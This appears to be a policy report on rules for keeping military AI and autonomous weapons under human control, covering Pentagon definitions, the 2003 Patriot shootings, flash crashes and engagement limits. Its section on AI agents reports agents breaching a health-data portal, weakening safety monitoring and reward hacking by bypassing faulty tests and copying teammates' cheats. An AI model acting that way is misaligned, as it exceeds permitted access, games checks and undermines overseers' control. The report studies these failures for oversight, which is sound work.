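# Rules to keep military AI under human control

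## What counts as an autonomous weapon and what losing control means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons predate the current AI boom. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them, could do this in the early 1990s, and dozens of armed forces have missile defences that can fire without anyone approving each shot.

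Since then drones have become cheap and numerous. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts drones' share of strike missions in Ukraine at roughly 80 percent on both sides. Most of these drones need a radio link to a pilot, and an enemy who jams the link can bring them down. A drone that can finish the attack alone does not have that weakness, which is a large part of the military case for autonomy. Militaries now also use software before the shot, to search video for targets and draw up options for commanders.

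The United States has the most detailed public rules for keeping people in charge of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and contains the definitions used in much of the debate. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no update appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 definitions probably still apply.

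### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from spotting a target to hitting it the kill chain. American officers commonly split it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something of interest, fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding whether to attack and with what. Engaging is the attack itself, and the assessment afterwards may start the sequence again.

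Machines now do much of the finding and fixing. The main American system, Maven Smart System, runs on software from Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Maven also helps users choose a weapon. They can pick a boxed target, see which weapons are nearby and compare them by, for example, how soon each could strike. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which relies on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, gives Maven's capacity as about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures are for targets processed, not strikes, and they don't show how many of the targets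 were correct.

Missiles have long steered themselves through their last seconds of flight, and drones are beginning to automate more than steering. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact, according to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

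That leaves the decision to attack, which US officials say humans make. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee. CNN, which reported the remark, added that US law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain AI may be used. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that could lead to more use of AI in designating targets.

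### Three kinds of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon picks the target. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

The Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack, counts as an autonomous weapon. Gregory Allen describes how this loitering munition works in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022). It stays over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and flies at the source when it detects a match. People choose the region and the library, but not the particular radar. Allen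 uses the example to point out that none of this needs machine learning. A weapon with quite simple software can be autonomous, and one that relies heavily on neural networks can fall outside the category if a person picks every target.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person monitors and can stop. For example, a gun on a warship may track incoming missiles and fire on them by itself, because a crew would be too slow to approve each burst, with a sailor ready to halt it. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator must be able to end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Weapons like this gun are exempt from the special senior review that the directive requires for other autonomous weapons when they defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people.

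A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has already selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" guided missile. The operator selects a group of tanks and launches the missile, which guides itself to them. If its seeker switches on only in flight, the crew's training and tactics must make it likely that only the chosen tanks are in view at that moment. The seeker cannot identify which targets the operator chose, so whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous depends on human procedure as much as on the hardware.

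The definition depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a case where the phrase is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, a semi-autonomous weapon comes very close to selecting targets.

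The definitions also mix capability with intended use. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets the operator selected. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. It could therefore be an autonomous weapon, but it reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one. The Turkish Kargu-2 may be the reverse case. Its manufacturer, STM, says that strikes with it are entirely the work of a human operator. After a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, however, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces without a data link to any operator, which STM disputes.

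Outside observers have trouble telling which mode a weapon was in, and experts disagree even about well-known cases. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly perform every step from detection to attack. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia the closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

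### Decision-support systems and AI agents

Maven belongs to a different class of software, decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or plans and formally leave the decision to a person. An AI agent goes further by pursuing a goal over many steps and using other software as tools. It is usually built on a large language model.

The Pentagon announced its own network of such agents in June 2026. The Department of War (the Defense Department's second name since September 2025) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target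 options ‘within seconds’* that concerns persist about the power and governance of such agents.

Whether the department's statement is right depends on what "select" means. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator and prioritise those already selected. On that reading, the software only proposes a target, and a person selects it by accepting the proposal. This distinction is defensible, but it becomes slight when the commander sees only the options that the agents have produced. In any case, the directive exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", along with cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms, so a planning tool on a headquarters computer would ordinarily fall outside it.

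### "In the loop" and "human judgment"

Journalists and politicians usually talk about a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop" instead of these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

"A human in the loop" is an imprecise phrase, because "the loop" could be any of several decisions. Allen of CSIS quotes two American officers who believed in 2021 that policy required a human in the loop. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, thought that "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise the attack. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, thought a human had to be in the decision-making process only for lethal effects on people. Murray's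 rule would let a gun shoot down drones unattended, which Pelini's would forbid. Someone could also satisfy Pelini's "at some point" by launching a Harpy, a weapon that nearly everyone describes as having no human in the loop.

The term "out of the loop" is no clearer. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition that covers robots able to select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, almost no weapon would qualify, since someone has to activate it. The Pentagon's test applies only to what happens after activation.

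Both officers were wrong about the policy. Allen pointed out in 2022 that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Defense Department policy. The 2023 directive doesn't use it either. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level for every situation. A commander who studies an area, sets the limits and launches an autonomous weapon may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody sees the target before the weapon hits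 it.

American diplomats have defended the vagueness as deliberate, arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the circumstances. That is reasonable, but the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove. Allies do not share the wording either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

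The order to rewrite the directive started an argument about its central definition. Bondar and Mande of CSIS observe that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and engage targets without an operator, not by its physical form. Officials nevertheless apply the definition to drones and munitions, while the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once makes more and more of the choices. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any "agent", in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. NSPM-11 supports their case because it requires AI systems in general, not only munitions, to be controllable.

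A more cautious article in Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions but not a wholesale overhaul. It calls for the Pentagon to explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents fit. Its example is "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for systems that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. The article finds it unclear how current policy classifies such systems.

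The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both hold that the current text leaves the status of targeting software in doubt, and the *Just Security* article concedes that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected systems rather than in any single weapon. They disagree about whether to change the core definition. The CSIS proposal is also inconsistent about the scope of its own definition. The formal wording covers software that selects and engages targets with no further human action, which would exclude Maven as long as a person approves each strike. But Bondar and Mande then describe it as covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Maven and perhaps a good deal of intelligence software.

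The narrow version seems right, and arguably follows from the existing test. If a program sends a drone to a target that no person chose, it would be odd to review the drone and exempt the program. The broad version would put constantly changing software through a procedure designed for weapons. Allen was already asking in 2022 whether a weapon would need another review every time its machine-learning model was retrained. Software that only makes recommendations still needs rules, but they could be of a different kind.

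### What it means to lose control

Writers on AI often warn of "loss of control" without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably achieve them. The paper names four requirements for control, which are easier to follow with an example, such as a commander using drones to guard a bridge.

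The commander must be able to set goals and reset them, for instance when a ceasefire begins. There must be a working control loop, in which someone or something repeatedly senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes. The system needs enough capacity, including speed, to deal with whatever gets in its way, which engineers call requisite variety. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. For example, a drone program that maximises the number of vehicles destroyed does not fit an order to keep a bridge open for refugees.

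For weapons, a narrower sense of losing control is more useful. The White House defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Control is then lost when the people responsible can no longer direct, correct or stop a system in time to matter. This can happen even if the system has no goals of its own. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this loss.

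Losing control of a weapon means being unable to intervene, whatever the weapon hits. This differs from what the Pentagon calls an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. A guided missile hitting the wrong house is an unintended engagement, and the cause might be a coding error, a decoy, jamming or a tired operator. If the battery commander sees the mistake and ceases fire, control was never lost. A drone that has stopped responding to orders might by luck hit only lawful targets, but its operators have still lost control of it.

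Deliberate misuse is also different from losing control of a weapon, since an officer who orders a working weapon to fire on a village still controls it. But Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In an army, this blurs the boundary between misuse and loss of control, because a government that forbade such attacks has lost control of the officer. When an enemy hijacks a drone, control passes to the enemy. A platoon can lose control of one drone to jamming while the brigade still controls the operation. A headquarters might also approve every strike and still find the campaign going in a direction nobody chose.

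### Four levels of rules

Rules to keep military AI under human control apply at four levels: the design of the system, the orders to a unit, national policy and law, and international law. For example, a limit on how long a drone may search for targets can exist at all four.

A limit on how long a weapon may search for targets can be built into its design as a timer. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or obtain further input from an operator. A built-in limit works without supervision, but only in conditions that its engineers foresaw. Orders are more adaptable. Rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom a unit may use force, could shorten the search to ten minutes near a town, and a commander can change them the same afternoon. However, they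 work only if people understand and obey them.

National policy determines which weapons a force may have and how it may use them. Under the directive, senior commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that require senior approval without first getting it. Policy can also change quickly. For example, one sentence of NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the subject. Statutes last longer, but US statutes on autonomous weapons mostly require the Pentagon to inform Congress. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition or a treaty. In the meantime, the general law of war applies.

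That law places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution means doing what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the fullest written statement of these duties. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces. The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet with an autonomous weapon. A commander who releases a Harpy judges the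 area as it is at launch, and if an ambulance parks beside the radar six hours later, there may be nobody in a position to notice.

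## How armed forces could lose control of an AI system

The crew of a Patriot missile battery can watch an attack as it happens and call it off, which a commander who launches a Harpy often cannot do. Even so, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. British and American investigators studied both shootings, which are probably the best-documented cases of a highly automated weapon attacking the wrong target in combat. Automated systems can also react to each other faster than people can intervene, and AI agents can exceed their instructions. There is little or no public record of either failure in military use, so the evidence comes mostly from the stock market and civilian software.

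### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. A radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire interceptor missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

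In the first shooting, over Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

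The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not only the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded a second set of IFF codes, which all coalition aircraft used.
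- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The engagement was unintended, but arguably not a loss of control, since the crew could have held their fire, although they had very little information suggesting they should.

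Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how US missiles shot down a US Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

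Hawley gives a different account of the order. After the Tornado shooting, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the computers could stay in automatic mode without firing. When a ballistic missile seemed to appear, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The apparent missile was a false track caused by radar interference. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which found White's jet.

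By Central Command's account, officers made a bad decision based on bad data, while by Hawley's, nobody decided to fire and the crews had lost control of the weapon when it launched. The public summary doesn't settle which account is right. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the summary gave no details.

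A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged the Patriot missile defence system a substantial success over the whole campaign. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the panel estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale even a tiny error rate is dangerous. For example, one mistaken shot per million observations would mean two shootings in two million.

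The panel also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require different training as well as different software. Officers acknowledged in an Army briefing that operators had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air (quoted in Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned.

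The Patriot's computer applied criteria that engineers had written in advance, so investigators could read them and see that they were too broad. A modern neural network might be better at telling a jet from a missile, but its accuracy can drop sharply in conditions unlike those in its training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that such failures are hard to detect because people cannot easily inspect the basis of the model's decisions.

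### Automated systems that react to each other

The ghost tracks came from radars on the same side interfering with each other. Automated systems can also fail together when each is working normally. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Share prices in New York had been falling all day, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9 percent, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. It then lost another 573 points, or about 5.5 percent, in five minutes.

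An automated program selling a large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index set off the flash crash of May 6, 2010. In their report, excerpted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), regulators warned that such a program can trigger extreme price movements, especially if it takes no account of price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the sequence. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the original seller, high-frequency traders and others pushed the futures down by about 3 percent. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. From 2:45, high-frequency programs bought and resold the same contracts to each other, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the slide, and prices soon recovered much of the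 loss.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual futures trades from the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. A test of any one of their programs might therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

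In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue that opposing military AI systems could escalate a fight before commanders understood what was happening. Each side's system, built to win a battle, might treat escalation as its best next move, even though both countries would be better off if neither escalated. They also doubt that having people involved would be enough to prevent this. Investors made the stock market's flash crash worse by selling in a panic, and a commander with minutes to respond to a warning may simply follow the machine's advice.

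A flash war, in which opposing AI systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, is plausible, but no case has been publicly documented. Language models have escalated conflicts in simulated war games, but they did not control real weapons. A flash war would also require both sides to let their systems use force without human approval. Even then, missiles and drones take time to arrive, whereas a stock trade takes a fraction of a second. The comparison with stock-market flash crashes therefore seems strongest for cyberattacks, jamming and short-range fights between drones, where decisions take longer than movement, and weaker for armies that need days to move. Deaths from a mistaken exchange of fire would also be irreversible, whereas prices can recover from a crash within an afternoon.

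After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule, which stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 percent within five minutes. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a military equivalent. States would agree on a measure of escalation, perhaps based on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. A treaty would require autonomous weapons and decision-support systems to pause or scale back attacks when the measure rose too quickly. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could work out what had happened.

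The three authors acknowledge that a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, while no one has that authority in a war. They also recognise that an aggressor might pursue its aims while staying below the threshold. Verification looks at least as hard, because a government that doubted whether its enemy's weapons would pause would be tempted to disable the breaker in its own. Paul Scharre, who helped to develop the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, asked in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" He said there were no good answers yet.

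A less ambitious idea is to help states tell accidents from attacks. *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems*, an Australian defence paper published by The Forge, warns that errors can cause escalation when the other side mistakes them for deliberate acts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" under which states would share information about the military machine-learning systems they deploy. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such an agreement might help governments recognise a malfunction before they retaliate, though it would not slow the machines down.

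### AI agents that exceed their instructions

Unlike a Patriot missile system, an AI agent can do things that its instructions did not permit. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government health-data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

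These incidents are valuable evidence because they happened outside a laboratory, but a list of cases doesn't show how often agents behave this way. Experiments can measure that, at least for one kind of task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. At least four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model.

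Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

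In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' work, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the record was empty and the sentence was left out.

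Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of agents whose record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. An honest teammate's warning in the team chat worked better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

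Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

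### How far the civilian evidence applies to weapons

None of Vaid's agents controlled a weapon, and all of them worked on programming problems with one broken test. The findings are most relevant to agents in a headquarters, which usually run on similar models. For example, a team of planning agents might have to produce strike options that pass an automated check on expected civilian harm. If the check had a flaw, one agent might adjust its estimates until an option passed, and the others might copy the method from the shared record. This hypothetical case shares the main features of the experiments: a rule, a faulty check and a record of what the check accepted. Military agents would also face dangers that Vaid did not test, such as false information planted by an enemy.

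The findings apply much less to munitions. A Harpy, for example, has no written instructions to reinterpret. The Patriot shootings are better evidence about such weapons, even though the technology is older.

Vaid's percentages are not reliable estimates for any military system, because a single sentence in the instructions raised the rate of cheating several times over, and one of the six models did not cheat at all. The need to test agents in groups probably does apply to military systems. An armed force that tested a single agent running Vaid's main model would have seen it cheat occasionally, and could have been badly surprised by how a team of the same agents behaved.

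### Plain error and misuse

Some researchers think ordinary mistakes are the larger danger, and much in military history supports them. Ding blames the way armed forces buy software. Contractors often settle the design years before soldiers try the system, when changes are already expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the early concept stage. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

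Mistakes like these can happen without much autonomy. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how an American cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Navy investigators called the shooting entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication and oversights, amid rushed training and failed equipment.

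A weapon that carries out every order will carry out unlawful ones, and it may replace soldiers who would have refused. Making the weapon more controllable does not prevent this and could even help the person giving the order. Rules that focus on malfunctions would not address this kind of misuse.

Ordinary errors have a much longer record of causing deaths than disobedient AI agents do. That is a good reason to fix known faults first, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous agents will be, because armed forces have only just started using them. The categories also overlap. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting, a fault produced the false track and an officer misunderstood what an order would do, but the automatic mode turned those mistakes into a launch.

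### Which rules address which failures

Each failure calls for a different main remedy, though most need more than one.

| Failure | Example | Rules that address it |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon misidentifies its target | The Patriot shootings | Narrow limits on targets and area; realistic testing; human approval backed by independent information |
| Automated systems react to each other too quickly | The flash crash | Limits on force and time; automatic pauses; agreements between states; decisions reserved for national leaders |
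| An AI agent exceeds its instructions | OpenAI's incidents and Vaid's experiments | Limits on the agent's access to data and tools; independent checks; a reliable way to stop it |
| Developers or commanders leave a known fault in place | The Dhahran timing error | Testing before fielding; a duty to correct faults; clear responsibility |
| A person misuses a weapon that works | An order to attack civilians | The law of war; oversight by legislatures and courts |

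Requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew did approve the shot. Narrower criteria for what counted as an anti-radiation missile might have saved it, as might the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the Defense Science Board later recommended. For teams of AI agents, Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. A headquarters could adopt both measures without a treaty, but a circuit breaker between enemies would need the enemy's cooperation.

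Rules that prevent one failure can expose forces to another. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred their crews from firing even in self-defence without its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Iraq turned out to have no more ballistic missiles to fire at them.

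## Limits on targets, area, time and force

A unit that has no time to approve each shot can still decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These engagement limits are older than AI. The Harpy's search region and its library of enemy radars are two examples.

One reason for these limits comes from the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, holds that people, not machines, must judge whether attacks are lawful. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), whoever activates an autonomous weapon must therefore assess beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. An officer could probably do this for ten square kilometres of empty desert over 20 minutes, but nobody could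 do it for a province over a month.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that called for combining three types of control and put limits on a weapon's use first among them.

### What a unit can limit

An autonomous weapon recognises its targets by a profile, such as the signal of a radar or the shape and heat of a tank, so a unit limits the weapon's targets by choosing which profiles to load. The ICRC would allow only profiles of objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and no profiles of people. Many other objects are lawful targets only while they are used for military purposes. For example, a civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front stops being a lawful target when that use ends, but its shape stays the same.

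The area is usually a box on a map, perhaps with forbidden zones around hospitals and villages. It determines what the weapon can come across. Enforcing this limit depends on navigation, because a drone with a jammed satellite receiver may not detect that it has left the box.

A time limit ends an operation before the commander's knowledge of the area gets too old. The ICRC notes that the chance of a relevant change grows with the length of the operation, the size of the area and the amount of movement in it. It adds that a technical feature such as an automatic switch-off does not by itself fulfil a commander's duty to take precautions.

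Limiting the number of attacks matters most for weapons that can fire repeatedly. A Harpy can attack only once, whereas a gun or a reusable drone can repeat a mistake until it runs out of ammunition. For a swarm, the limit has to cover all the drones together. A unit can also choose a smaller warhead, which reduces the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes.

Finally, a unit can set conditions, such as daylight, clear weather or the absence of civilians. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This is the hardest limit to build into a machine, because a drone that can recognise a tank may be unable to tell whether a family is in the house behind it. People have to check that the area is clear of civilians and keep it that way, for instance with barriers.

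### "This tank formation" and "any tank of this model"

Permission to attack "this tank formation" covers particular vehicles that someone has found and considered, such as six tanks on a known road at a known time. The permission ends when the weapon has destroyed all six.

Permission to attack "any tank of this model" has no such end. It covers every matching tank in the area, including tanks nobody knew about when the commander gave the order. One might be abandoned beside a clinic, and another might have a friendly crew that captured it last week. In Ukraine both armies use the T-72, so the model does not show which side a tank is on.

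Directive 3000.09 mentions a "specific target group" only in its first permission, so a weapon that looks for any tank of a given model is autonomous and normally needs senior approval.

The broader permission may be lawful. Tanks are military by nature, and scouts may have good reason to believe that every tank in a valley belongs to the enemy. But nobody has selected the individual tanks, so the limits on area and time have to provide much of the control that selection would otherwise provide.

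A narrow permission can also become a broad one during the flight. In an example from Just Security, a swarm sent to attack a tank formation arrives after the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for stray tanks, its attacks arguably no longer follow from the commander's original judgment. If it then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target was responsible. A simple remedy would be to have the permission lapse when the formation scatters, so that the swarm needs a new order.

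### The directive and the HALO Act

The directive calls for enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to the intended time and area, and to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", or else break off or request operator input, so the rule is not absolute. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version required only a time limit. The 2023 version added the area but replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

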